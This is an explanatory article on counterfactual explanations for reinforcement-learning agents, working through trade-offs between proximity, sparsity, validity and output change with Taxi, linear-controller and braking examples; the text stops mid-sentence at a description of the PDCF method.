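# Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement-learning agents: trading off small input changes, large output changes and few changed features

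## What is a counterfactual explanation of an agent's decision?

A counterfactual explanation explains a decision by describing a similar case in which the decision would have been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of a lender that turned down a loan applicant because her income was £30,000 but would have given her the loan if it had been £45,000. The applicant learns how the decision depended on the facts about her, which she can check, dispute or act on, without learning how the lender's model works inside.

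Researchers have since applied the idea to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take a series of actions. A counterfactual explanation of the agent's decision describes a similar situation in which it would have taken a different action. Such work is still fairly rare. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and describes counterfactuals as under-represented among them.

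### States, actions and values

Gymnasium's *Taxi*, a small practice environment, illustrates the basic terms. A taxi drives on a five-by-five grid with four stops, named Red, Green, Yellow and Blue. A passenger waits at one stop and wants to go to another. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. Here it has four features: the taxi's row, its column, the passenger's location (a stop or inside the taxi) and the destination. That makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The agent has six *actions*: south, north, east, west, pick up and drop off. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that the designer sets to steer learning. The reward is −1 for an ordinary step, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and +20 for a delivery, which ends the episode.

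A *policy*, π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It can select a single action, π(s) = a, or assign every action a probability, π(a|s). The goal of training is a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ usually reduces the weight of later rewards. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

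In one state, the taxi and the passenger are both on Red, in the top left corner, and the destination is Yellow, four squares to the south. Without discounting, a perfect driver loses 1 point for the pick-up and 4 for the drive and earns 20, so Q(s, pick up) = 15. Driving north into the wall wastes a step and gives 14. Trying to drop off a passenger who is not in the car gives 5. A good policy therefore picks up the passenger. Comparing these values is one way to explain that choice, and a counterfactual is another.

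### The counterfactual state

A *counterfactual state* is an altered version of the state being explained, in which the agent's output differs. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches for such states around the corner state just described, treating the policy as a black box. It checks the agent's action in every state one unit of change away, then two units away, and so on. It can stop at the first distance where some action differs from the original, because it has already ruled out every closer state.

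Changing one feature by one unit was enough to change the trained agent's action. When the taxi started one row lower, the agent drove north towards the passenger instead of picking up. When the passenger was at Green instead of Red, it drove south to get around a wall. Changing the destination mostly didn't affect the pick-up, as it should. An untrained agent in the same corner drove north into the wall, and changing single features switched its action to west or east with no pattern. A counterfactual therefore describes how the policy behaves, and is a guide to the right action only if the policy is good.

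Saliency maps, the better-known way to explain a single action, mark the parts of the input that influenced it, typically as bright patches over a game screen. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes the usual method, which is to blur or remove a part of the image, run the policy again, and score that part by how much the output changed. Researchers used such maps to find that a poor *Ms. Pac-Man* agent was not attending to the ghosts. For the taxi in its corner, a saliency map would mark the taxi's position and the passenger's location as important and the destination as much less so. It would not show where the passenger would have to be for the taxi to drive south. A counterfactual gives that location and the resulting action, but it shows only one point at which the decision changes, whereas the map ranks all the features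 at once.

### What makes one counterfactual better than another

The trained taxi agent chooses an action other than pickup in most of the 500 states, so there are many candidate counterfactuals. The choice among them depends mostly on four properties.

A counterfactual is *valid* if it produces the different output that the user asked for. A counterfactual for "why pick up?" is valid if the agent takes any other action, whereas one for "why not south?" is valid only if the agent goes south. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, almost any change in the state alters the output a little, so *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) requires the two outputs to differ by more than a threshold δ. Validity is binary and is separate from the output change, which is how far the output moves.

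*Proximity* is how close the counterfactual is to the original under a stated distance function, and *sparsity* is how few features differ between them. Three norms cover the common cases: L0 counts the changed features, L1 adds up the absolute changes, and L2 is the straight-line length of the change. Suppose the counterfactual leaves the passenger at Red but puts the taxi near the opposite corner:

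| Feature | Original | Counterfactual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi row | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Taxi column | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Passenger | Red | Red | 0 |
| Destination | Yellow | Yellow | 0 |

Here L0 = 2, L1 = 3 + 4 = 7, and L2 = √(3² + 4²) = 5. For the counterfactual that shifts the taxi down one row, all three norms equal 1, so it is better by every norm. The choice is usually harder, because the closest candidate, the sparsest one and the one with the largest output change are often three different states.

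The numbers also depend on how the state is encoded. Red, Green, Yellow and Blue have the codes 0 to 3, but differences between these codes don't measure distance, so Elashkin and Grumberg count any change in such a label as 1. Gymnasium packs all four features into a single integer. Moving the taxi one row changes that integer by 100, while moving the passenger from Red to Green changes it by 4, so the difference between two integers would be a poor measure of how similar the states are.

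*Plausibility* means that the counterfactual state could occur in the environment. (Papers on classifiers often describe it as closeness to the data manifold, the region where real examples lie.) In 100 of the taxi's 500 states, the passenger is waiting at the destination. Four of these occur only after a delivery, when the episode is over, and the other 96 never occur. A search that ignores plausibility can still return one of them. Elashkin and Grumberg found the corner pick-up stable for only three of the four possible destinations, and the exception is very likely Red, where the passenger already stands. If so, one of the "nearest counterfactuals" is a state where the agent never has to act, so its output there means little.

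Gajcin and Dusparic list three further properties. *Actionability* rules out changes to features that nobody can alter, *causality* requires changes to respect the causal links between features, and *recourse* means giving the user a sequence of actions that leads to the counterfactual. There is little agreement on how to score any of these properties. In a 2022 AIhub interview, *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning*, Gajcin noted that each method takes a slightly different approach.

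### The two-part loss

Wachter and colleagues put validity and proximity into one expression, and much of the later work extends it or reacts to it. For an original input x, a model f and a desired output y', they look for the candidate x' that minimises

L(x') = λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

The squared term is zero when the model returns exactly the desired output y', and it grows quickly as the output moves away from y'. The term d(x, x') is the distance between the original input x and the candidate x'. Wachter and colleagues suggest L1 distance as a first choice, with each feature's change divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies in the data. The factor λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance.

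Suppose y' = 1. Candidate A is at distance 1 and gives an output of 0.6, while candidate B is at distance 2 and gives 0.9. With λ = 1, the losses are 1.16 for A and 2.01 for B, so A has the lower loss. With λ = 10, they are 2.6 and 2.1, so B does. The two losses are equal at λ ≈ 6.7.

Gajcin and Dusparic describe λ as the balance between the two terms, and the original procedure adjusts this balance during the search. It minimises the loss, then repeatedly raises λ and minimises again until the output is close enough to y'. Validity is therefore almost a hard requirement, and the search uses proximity to choose among the candidates that meet it.

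The loss has no term for plausibility, so the search can return impossible inputs. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance-exam score and their race, which the data code as 0 or 1. They searched for changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They corrected this by searching once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the closer result. Using the weighted L1 distance as well made the answers readable. For example, one student with an exam score of 39 would have had an average prediction with a score of 34.

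For a policy, the term (f(x') − y')² must also change, because the difference between two action numbers, such as the taxi's 0 for south and 4 for pick up, measures nothing. One can use the probability of the desired action instead. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna, Neal and colleagues, 2021) keeps a squared distance, measured in a compressed representation of the game screen, and adds a term that falls as that probability rises.

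Explaining an RL agent is a different task from using RL to find counterfactuals for a classifier, though papers on the two have similar titles. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (Saleem, Raza and Williams, 2026) is an example of the second. Its agent edits one feature of a data record at a time and receives a reward of 10 when the classifier's prediction flips, minus penalties for the number of features changed and for how far the edits move the record.

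### What differs when the model is an agent

An agent's policy superficially resembles a classifier because it takes a state as input and outputs an action, and the first counterfactual methods for RL treated it as one. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that treating a policy as a classifier leaves out too much.

A classifier comes with a training set, which researchers use both to search for counterfactuals and to judge what is realistic. An agent learns from its own interactions and has no such set. Researchers can run the policy and record the states it visits as a substitute, but the record covers only what this policy does. How much the lack of a training set matters depends on the method. Wachter's original method constructs synthetic points from random starting values, although the survey describes it as searching the training data. It needs data mainly to scale the distance and to keep values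 within the observed range. The lack of a training set is therefore a smaller obstacle to finding counterfactuals than to judging whether they are plausible.

RL researchers can use the agent's environment to judge whether a counterfactual is plausible, a resource that loan decisions lack. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, tested this on a simulated bike-sharing network with five stations and 38 state features. They called a counterfactual plausible if no station held more bikes than its capacity, none lent out more than its capacity, and every shortage stayed below capacity. A generative network trained on recorded states met all three conditions in 82% of cases. Three methods that reach counterfactuals by taking actions in the simulator met them in every case. But these methods took about 35 to 191 seconds per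 counterfactual, while the generative network took less than a millisecond. The researchers also had to modify the simulator first so that it could restart from any intermediate state.

An agent's state also depends on its earlier actions, and the reason for its current action may be several steps in the past or future. In one of the survey's examples, an agent turns right because it picked up a blue key earlier and is now heading for the blue lock. Gajcin and Dusparic also show a chess position and a counterfactual that closely resembles it on the board, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. Feature distance doesn't capture this, so RL needs a measure of reachability, the number of environment steps between two states.

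Besides features, the survey lists goals, preferences among objectives, outside events, and social or legal expectations as causes of an agent's action. In its example, a passenger notices that a taxi is taking a long route. No change to the streets would explain this, but a change of goal does. The taxi is on its way to collect someone else, and it would have taken the short route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger. Similarly, a car that fails to brake might have braked if it had given safety more weight than speed. The output to change may also be a whole plan or policy rather than a single action, since passengers are more likely to ask why the car chose a route than why the steering angle changed by two degrees.

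Whether something counts as a feature or a goal depends partly on how the designer defines the state. In Gymnasium's taxi environment, the destination is one of the four state features, so an ordinary search can change it. In the survey's taxi example, the current goal is not part of the state, so the same search would never change it. Gajcin and Dusparic want explanations to cover both features and goals, but they leave open how to measure the distance between two goals. Counting changes with L0 does not solve this, because a new goal and a taxi one square further south each count as one change.

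## Why can a counterfactual not be closest, sparsest and most different at once?

The original state has the best possible proximity and sparsity, because its distance from itself is zero and none of its features have changed, but the agent's output is also unchanged. Changing the output means losing some proximity and some sparsity, and how much depends on how strongly the agent responds to each feature.

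A small controller makes this easy to work out. It computes one number, such as a braking force, from three features on a common scale:

output = 3a + 2b + c

In the original state the three features a, b and c are all 0, so the output is 0. A user wants to know what would have raised it to 6. Each unit of a adds 3 to the output, each unit of b adds 2 and each unit of c adds 1. Many different changes would therefore raise the output to 6.

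### The closest change and the sparsest change

The smallest change in L2 (straight-line) length that raises the output by a given amount follows the direction in which the output rises fastest, (3, 2, 1). A change of t · (3, 2, 1) adds 9t + 4t + t = 14t to the output. Raising the output by 6 therefore takes t = 6/14, which changes all three features by (1.29, 0.86, 0.43), a length of 1.60.

L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, so a unit of change counts the same in every feature, and it is best to put all of the change into a. The smallest change by L1 is therefore (2, 0, 0), which moves one feature but has an L2 length of 2.00. L2 favors spreading the change across features because it squares each feature's change. The first unit of change in a adds 1 to the squared length and the second adds 3, so moving a less and moving b and c a little gives a shorter L2 length.

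| Change (a, b, c) | Output change | Features changed | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.29, 0.86, 0.43) | 6 | 3 | 2.57 | 1.60 |
| (1.38, 0.92, 0) | 6 | 2 | 2.31 | 1.66 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 6 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (1.60, 0, 0) | 4.8 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

In the last row, the change is limited to a length of 1.60 and a single feature, and the output rises by only 4.8. Any two of the three aims (a length of 1.60, one changed feature and an output change of 6) are possible together, but no change achieves all three. Proximity and sparsity don't always conflict; if the output depended on a alone, (2, 0, 0) would be both the closest and the sparsest change. But a larger output change would still need a larger move.

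The law-school data of Wachter and colleagues show the same pattern. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. A search using squared L2 distance, scaled by how much each feature varies, lowered the score to 33.1 and the average to 3.5. A search using their scaled L1 distance lowered the score slightly further, to 32.4, but left the average unchanged.

However, minimizing L1 distance doesn't always give the sparsest change. Suppose that a can move by at most 1, so it can add at most 3 to the output. The smallest L1 change that reaches 6 is then (1, 1.5, 0), in which a and b each add 3, and its distance is 2.5. The change (0, 3, 0) also reaches 6 and moves only one feature instead of two, but its L1 distance is 3.

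### A penalty stops short of the target

The two-part loss of Wachter and colleagues treats the squared gap between the output and its target as a soft penalty: a candidate may miss the target if it saves enough distance. With squared L2 distance, the best change for the controller again has the form t · (3, 2, 1), and its loss is

λ · (14t − 6)² + 14t²

Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 6λ / (1 + 14λ), so the output is 84λ / (1 + 14λ). This is 3.5 at λ = 0.1, 5.6 at λ = 1 and 5.96 at λ = 10. The output stays below the target of 6 for any finite λ because the squared gap is almost flat near the target, so the last small step would reduce the penalty by very little but still add distance.

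L1 distance has a similar problem. The search changes only a, and the output stops at 6 − 1/(6λ), which is 5.83 at λ = 1 and 4.33 at λ = 0.1. When λ is 1/36 or less, the best solution is to change nothing.

Whether a shortfall matters depends on the decision. If the user asked about a braking force of roughly 6, then 5.6 may be close enough. But if an emergency brake engages at exactly 6, a state with an output of 5.6 isn't a counterfactual, because the agent does the same thing as before.

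The alternative is a hard constraint, under which the search minimises distance only among changes that reach 6. Wachter and colleagues' formula amounts to this in theory, because it takes the maximum over λ, and with no upper limit on λ the penalty for any miss is infinite. In practice their search stops at a finite λ, so small misses remain. They looked for changes that would give women in a diabetes dataset a predicted risk of 0.5, and all three answers they print had a risk of 0.51.

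A method can also keep validity out of the loss. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) searches for sequences of actions that lead from the current state to one where the agent would take the desired action. It scores each sequence by a weighted sum of how short it is, how likely it is under the agent's own policy, and how reliable it is when the environment is random. It then discards every sequence that ends in a state where the agent doesn't choose the desired action, and returns the best of the rest.

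A hard constraint is sometimes impossible to satisfy. If each of the controller's features could change by at most 0.9, the output could rise to at most 5.4. A constrained search would return nothing, while a search with a penalty would still return a near miss, which might be useful to the user. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) required its alternative action sequences to avert a failure. It found such a sequence for 89% of 247 crashes of a simulated car on a highway. The other crashes may have been unavoidable within the five steps it could change, or the search may have missed a solution.

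### Rewarding a bigger output change can fail

If a user wants the output to be as different as possible, it may seem natural to drop the target and reward every increase. The search would then maximise

β · (output change) − L1 distance

For the controller, changing a by one unit adds 3β to the score and subtracts 1. At β = 0.3, this lowers the score by 0.1, and changing b or c lowers it too, so the best answer is to change nothing. At β = 0.4, each unit of a raises the score by 0.2, so the score grows without limit and there is no best answer. At the threshold between these cases, β = 1/3, every change to a alone scores exactly zero. No value of β leads the search to pick out a moderate change.

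There are several ways to repair this:

- *A target.* The search must reach 6, by a constraint or a penalty, and gets nothing for going further.
- *A cap.* The reward counts output changes only up to 6. For any β above 1/3 the answer is then (2, 0, 0), but below 1/3 it is still no change.
- *Feature bounds.* If each feature can move by at most 4, then β = 0.4 gives (4, 0, 0) and an output of 12. The answer is finite, but the size of the change comes from the bound and not from anything the user asked for.
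- *A squared cost.* With squared L2 distance in place of L1, each further step costs more than the one before. The output change comes to 7β, so β = 6/7 reaches 6, by the same change as the L2 search above.

A squared penalty is the only one of these repairs that lets β control the output change smoothly, but it works this neatly only because the controller is linear. In a real policy, the relation between β and the output change varies from state to state and the designer doesn't know it in advance, so a target is easier to state and check.

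Action probabilities can't exceed 1, so a reward for the probability of the desired action can't grow forever. But with a large β, the search may still move far from the original input just to raise that probability from 0.98 to 0.99, even though the agent already takes the desired action.

### How the weight on sparsity decides the number of features

L1 distance doesn't guarantee sparsity, so some methods add a separate L0 term, which counts the changed features. *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series* (Lang, Ilg and colleagues, 2022) compares two counterfactuals for the same recording. One makes tiny changes to every feature at every time step, and the other makes larger changes to a few. The first has the smaller L1 distance, although the second is easier to read and act on.

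The sparsest counterfactual can be further away than one that changes more features if a feature has less effect the further it moves. If a controller's output were 3√a + 3√b, with a and b both starting at 0, reaching 6 through a alone would take a change of 4. Changing a and b by 1 each would also reach 6, at an L1 distance of only 2.

Lang and colleagues train a generator network with a weighted sum of five terms, for realism, the target class, L1, L0 and smoothness over time. They write that the system learns the trade-off among these aims during training. But that trade-off still depends on the five weights, which someone has to set.

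For the linear controller, it is possible to calculate exactly what a weight on L0 does. Suppose the output must reach 6 and the search minimises

L2 length + μ · (number of changed features)

The shortest change that moves one feature has length 6/3 = 2.00. With two features it is 6/√(9 + 4) = 1.66, and with all three it is 6/√(9 + 4 + 1) = 1.60. Moving a second feature shortens the change by 0.34, and moving the third shortens it by another 0.06, but each extra feature adds a penalty of μ. So the search changes one feature if μ is above about 0.34, two if μ is between about 0.06 and 0.34, and three if μ is below about 0.06.

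These switching points depend on the requested output change and on how length is measured. If the user asks for an output change of 12 instead of 6, all the lengths double and so do the switching points, to about 0.67 and 0.12. A weight of μ = 0.5 then selects two features, whereas for a change of 6 it selects one. A designer who tuned μ on one state could therefore get explanations that change more features in another, even though the controller responds to its features in the same way. If the designer uses squared length, the switching points for an output change of 6 become about 1.23 and 0.20. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021), which deals with credit-scoring models, notes more generally that weights are hard to choose when aims compete and have different scales.

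### An option that no weighted sum selects

Tuning the weights more carefully doesn't solve every problem. Suppose a search over some other, nonlinear agent has found three valid counterfactuals:

| Candidate | Features changed | Distance | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 + μ |
| B | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 + 2μ |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 + 3μ |

One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. None of these three dominates another, because each candidate in the table is closer but less sparse than the one above it. All three are therefore *Pareto-optimal*, and together they form the Pareto front, the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one aim without getting worse on another.

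Yet no weight μ selects B. B scores lower than A only if 4.5 + 2μ < 5 + μ, which means μ < 0.5. It scores lower than C only if 4.5 + 2μ < 2 + 3μ, which means μ > 2.5, and no μ satisfies both conditions. As μ rises, the choice switches directly from C to A at μ = 1.5, where A and C both score 6.5 and B scores 7.5.

On a graph of distance against the number of features, a straight line from A to C passes through 3.5 at two features. B lies above that line, at 4.5, and a weighted sum can never select a point above such a line. The linear controller doesn't have this problem, because its two-feature distance, 1.66, is below 1.80, the midpoint between its distances for one and three features.

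For a user who can take in at most two changed features, B is the closest option, and a constraint of at most two features finds it immediately. A weighted sum rejects B because going from A to B adds a feature and reduces the distance by only 0.5, while going from B to C adds another and reduces it by 2.5. That rejection is reasonable if the user is always willing to trade features for distance at the same rate.

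### How a genetic algorithm approximates the front

Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that a search should return the Pareto front instead of a single answer. Their method works on classifiers and other predictive models, and it minimises four quantities separately:

1. the gap between the prediction and the desired range, which is zero anywhere inside that range;
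2. the distance to the original, averaged over numerical and categorical features;
3. the number of changed features (L0);
4. the distance to the nearest observed data point, as a stand-in for plausibility.

The quantities conflict because it is harder to move the prediction into the desired range when the candidate must also stay close to the original, change few features and resemble real data. The first quantity works like the cap described above, because it stops improving once the prediction is inside the range. The fourth is a rough measure of resemblance to real data. *CountARFactuals* (2024) points out that a candidate can be close both to the original and to one observed point and still lie in a region where data are scarce.

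For a linear controller, one can compute the front by hand. For a complicated model, Dandl and colleagues approximate it with a modified version of NSGA-II, a general-purpose genetic algorithm. It needs only the model's outputs, so it can treat the model as a black box. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates and repeats the same steps in each generation:

1. It creates new candidates by mixing the feature values of existing ones and changing some at random.
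2. It pools old and new candidates and sorts them into fronts. The first front holds every candidate that no other dominates. The second holds those that only members of the first front dominate, and so on.
3. It fills the next generation from the first front, then from the second, until the next front no longer fits.
4. It ranks that last front by *crowding distance*, which measures how far a candidate is from its neighbours, and keeps the most isolated ones. This prevents the population from bunching up around one compromise.

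With A, B and C in the pool, all three would be in the first front, although no weighted sum selects B. A candidate with three changed features and a distance of 4.7 would be in the second front, because both B and C dominate it.

The search stops after a set number of generations or when the *hypervolume* stops growing. The hypervolume is the size of the region of possible scores that the solutions found so far dominate. Neither rule guarantees that the search has found the true front.

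Dandl and colleagues adapted the algorithm for counterfactuals. They calculate crowding distance from the feature values as well as the four scores, so that two candidates with similar scores can both survive if they change different features. They occasionally reset features to their original values, which keeps the candidates sparse. They also start the search with more changes to the features that most affect the prediction, and draw new values that fit a candidate's other features. In their benchmark, the last two modifications traded sparsity for closeness, producing counterfactuals that were nearer to the original and to the observed data but changed more features.

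In one example, a 22-year-old woman wants a loan of 5,951 over 48 months. The model gave her a 0.41 probability of being a good credit risk, and the search aimed for at least 0.5. It found 136 counterfactuals, of which 82 reached the target. All 82 changed the length of the loan, and 86% of them changed the amount. The new lengths and amounts were never higher than the originals, which suggests that making the loan shorter and smaller is what raises this model's prediction.

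The other 54 missed the target because validity was only one of four aims. A candidate that misses it can still be Pareto-optimal if it is very close to the original. The original always belongs to the front under these four aims, because nothing else has a distance of zero. Dandl and colleagues reduce the problem by moving candidates that miss the target to the back of the sorting, but in this example many still appeared among the results. Gajcin and Dusparic also use NSGA-II in ACTER, but make validity a hard constraint and trade off only the other aims. This seems the better choice for explaining an agent's action, since a state where the agent acts as before doesn't show what would change that action.

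### Who has to choose

Besides weighted sums, constraints and Pareto fronts, the scorecard paper describes *ordered priorities*. The designer ranks the aims, and the search optimises them in that order without worsening the result for any earlier aim. If sparsity comes first, the controller's answer is (2, 0, 0). If L2 length comes first, the answer is the three-feature change, and sparsity has no influence because no other change is equally short. Solvers therefore often allow some slack. The two-feature change qualifies if the length may exceed its minimum by 5%, and the one-feature change qualifies if it may exceed it by 25%.

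| Approach | What someone sets beforehand | Example for the controller, with an output of 6 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A weight for each aim | μ = 0.2 | (1.38, 0.92, 0) |
| Constraints | Limits on all aims but one | At most one feature | (2, 0, 0) |
| Ordered priorities | A ranking, and any slack | L2 length first, 5% slack | (1.38, 0.92, 0) |
| Pareto front | Only the list of aims | L2 length and number of features | All three best changes |

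With a weighted sum, the developer usually chooses the trade-off before anyone has seen the options. The weights are hard for users to interpret because few people could say whether one more changed feature is worth 0.2 or 0.5 units of distance. Gajcin and Dusparic add that each run gives only one counterfactual, so offering alternatives means running the search again with other weights. Limits such as "at most two features" and the slack allowed in a ranking are easier to discuss with users, but a badly chosen limit can exclude a much better option just beyond it.

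A Pareto front lets users weigh the aims after they see the results, rather than in advance. *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package that includes the method of Dandl and colleagues, presents this as the front's advantage. This removes one arbitrary decision, but someone still has to choose the aims and how to measure each. If plausibility is not among the aims, the front may be full of impossible states.

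It also leaves the user with a list. A loan applicant is unlikely to compare 82 counterfactuals. Dandl and colleagues summarise them in plots but leave open how users should find the one that suits them. For images, *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) plots the front in three dimensions and shows some of the altered images beside it, which is more useful to a developer than to a passenger in a car. Some lists are short enough to show in full. ACTER gave an average of 2.36 alternatives per highway crash. The choice of algorithm may also have little to do with users. Gajcin and colleagues replaced RACCER's tree search with NSGA-II in one variant, and said they did this to reduce computation.

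When the only remaining trade-off is between distance and the number of changed features, the designer can use constraints to find the whole front. The designer requires that the counterfactual produce the desired action, then searches for the closest one with at most one changed feature, at most two, and so on. This finds options like B, which weighted sums miss, and gives at most one entry for each number of changed features. The user can then see how much closer the counterfactual gets with each additional feature, and stop where the explanation becomes too long.

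## How can a change in the agent's output be measured?

The linear controller returned a single number, so subtraction was enough to measure its output change. Most agents choose from a list of actions instead, and a "different output" can then mean several things. The weakest requirement, which is enough for a question like "why pick up?", is that the agent takes some other action in the counterfactual state s' than in the original state s:

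π(s') ≠ π(s)

A question like "why not south?" needs a stronger requirement, which names the alternative action a':

π(s') = a'

*Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) defines a counterfactual state as valid if the agent chooses a specified alternative action there. Every state that meets this requirement also meets the weaker one, that the agent choose any different action, so the closest counterfactual under the stricter requirement is never closer than under the weaker one. Both requirements compare only the agent's top actions and ignore how strongly the agent preferred each one to the alternatives.

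### Near ties

An agent that learns action values usually takes the action with the highest value, even if the runner-up is almost as good. Suppose the taxi is in row 2, column 3 (counting from 0). The passenger is at Green, two rows up and one column to the right, and wants to go to Yellow. Driving north first and driving east first both reach her in three steps, so for a perfect driver both are worth 8. A trained agent's estimates are usually slightly off, perhaps like this:

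| Taxi's position | Distance from original | Q(north) | Q(east) | Lead of east | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8.02 | 7.99 | −0.03 | North |
| One row up | 1 | 8.98 | 9.01 | 0.03 | East |
| Two rows up | 2 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 | East |

One row up, the agent drives east, so this state is a valid counterfactual for "why not east?" at the smallest possible distance. But the two directions are equally good there, with a value of 9 each, and the action changes only because of errors of a few hundredths. A user may look for a reason the row matters when there is none. Two rows up, the taxi is level with the passenger and driving north would hit a wall, so the agent has a reason to go east.

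If the features are continuous and the action values change smoothly, the closest counterfactual always lies at a near tie, because the top two actions have equal values on the boundary between them. Such a counterfactual helps a developer locate the boundary, but not judge how much the choice between the two actions matters. Retraining the agent with a different random seed might even reverse that choice.

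### What a margin costs

One way to exclude near ties is to require that the named action beats every other action b by at least a margin κ. For a policy that gives probabilities, the requirement is

π(a'|s') − π(b|s') ≥ κ for every b ≠ a'

The same formula works for action values, with Q in place of π. In the taxi example, any value margin above 0.03 and up to 1 rules out the state one row up, so the distance to the closest counterfactual increases from 1 to 2.

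With a continuous feature, the cost rises more gradually. Suppose a car either brakes or keeps its speed, and its probability of braking when it is g metres behind the car ahead is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2(30 − g))). In the original state, the gap is 40 metres, so the probability of braking is 12%.

| Margin κ | Probability of braking | Gap needed | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30 m | 10 m |
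| 0.8 | 90% | 19 m | 21 m |
| 0.98 | 99% | 7 m | 33 m |
| 0.998 | 99.9% | Impossible | – |

In the last row, the formula gives a gap of −4.5 metres, which would mean the two cars overlap. Even the 7-metre answer may be of little use, because most people already expect a car to brake at 7 metres and want to know what it does between 7 and 40 metres.

A search can also build the margin into its loss. Gajcin describes a term that Van Looveren and Klaise designed for classifiers:

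max(score of the original class − best score of any other class, −κ)

The term falls as another class overtakes the original one, then stays at −κ once the lead reaches κ. This caps the reward for changing the output, unlike the probability term of Olson and colleagues.

Agents that learn only action values have no probabilities to compare. To judge how likely a sequence of actions is under such a policy, Gajcin converts the values to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^Q(s,a) by its sum over all actions. Setting a margin on these probabilities is risky because they depend on the scale of the rewards. With the taxi two rows up, softmax gives east about 61% and north 22%. If the designer multiplied every reward by ten, the best policy would stay the same, but east would get more than 99.9%. A margin on the values themselves is easier to interpret, because a lead of 1 in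 this environment means one wasted step.

### Thresholds for continuous actions

For a continuous action, such as how hard to brake, the threshold δ on the output change gives the requirement

|π(s') − π(s)| > δ

The designer can choose δ by working backwards from a consequence that users would notice. If a car brakes harder by δ metres per second squared for two seconds, it ends up ½ · δ · 2² = 2δ metres further back. If users care about a difference of one car length, say 5 metres, δ should be 2.5. Setting δ to 0.1 would accept a difference of 20 centimetres. The calculation assumes that the agent keeps up the extra braking for two seconds, so it is only a rough guide for an agent that revises its action many times a second.

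The threshold also applies to changes in either direction, so a state can meet it whether the car brakes harder or more gently. For continuous actions, Gajcin suggests a target range instead, such as braking at between 4 and 6 metres per second squared, but she tests only discrete actions.

### Changes in estimated value

A user may care less about the action than about how well the agent expects to do. Gajcin allows for this by defining the outcome as any function that assigns a number to a state. It could record whether the car exceeds a speed limit that the user has set, or it could be the agent's own value estimate, which gives the requirement

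|V(s') − V(s)| > ε

This requirement is demanding if ε is large, but it isn't simply a stricter version of the others, because either the value or the action can change while the other stays the same. For example, moving the taxi up one row raises its estimated value from 8.02 to 9.01 almost entirely because it is a step closer to the passenger, and the choice between north and east hardly affects the increase.

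For a question about an action, a more useful quantity is what the agent would lose in the counterfactual state by sticking to its original action a:

Q(s', a') − Q(s', a)

This is 0.03 one row up and 1.00 two rows up, which separates the near tie from the meaningful change. But all of these are the agent's own estimates, and an agent with poor estimates can be confidently wrong. Checking the actual return requires running the agent over whole trajectories.

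### Random choices and actions with several parts

Some policies sample actions from a probability distribution, so the agent may act differently each time it is in the same state. If it turns left with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49, two samples differ about half the time. A test that compares single samples would often accept the original state as its own counterfactual.

It is safer to compare the probabilities. *Total variation distance* does this for all actions at once:

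½ · Σ |π(a|s') − π(a|s)|, summed over all actions a

If the probabilities of left and right go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the most likely action changes, but the distance between the two distributions is only 0.02. If they go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.55 and 0.45, the most likely action stays the same, but the distance is 0.40 and the agent turns right nine times as often. When the user asks about one action, the change in that action's probability is enough. It is also easy to put into words, for example by saying that in 100 such situations the car would have braked 90 times instead of 12.

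Actions with several parts cause a different problem. The instruction "move five bikes from station 2 to station 4" has an origin, a destination and a number. Moving six bikes is technically another action, so it meets the weakest requirement, but hardly anyone would call it a different decision. The designer can instead define a set of acceptable actions, such as all those that send bikes to station 3, and require π(s') to be in that set.

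If the parts of an action are continuous, each needs its own threshold, because steering and braking are measured in different units and can't be added together. Suppose the thresholds are 5 degrees and 2.5 metres per second squared, and the counterfactual changes the steering by 2 degrees and the braking by 3 metres per second squared. Dividing each change by its threshold gives 0.4 and 1.2, with an average of 0.8. The counterfactual passes if only one part has to exceed 1, but fails if the average does. Requiring only one large change seems better for most questions, since a car that brakes much harder has changed its behaviour even if it steers as before.

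### Searching on a simpler copy of the agent

All these measures need access to the agent's output, and some search methods also need to know how that output responds to small changes in each feature. This is difficult when the agent's input is an image. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* gets around the problem by searching on a simpler copy of the agent. The method, PDCF, has four steps:

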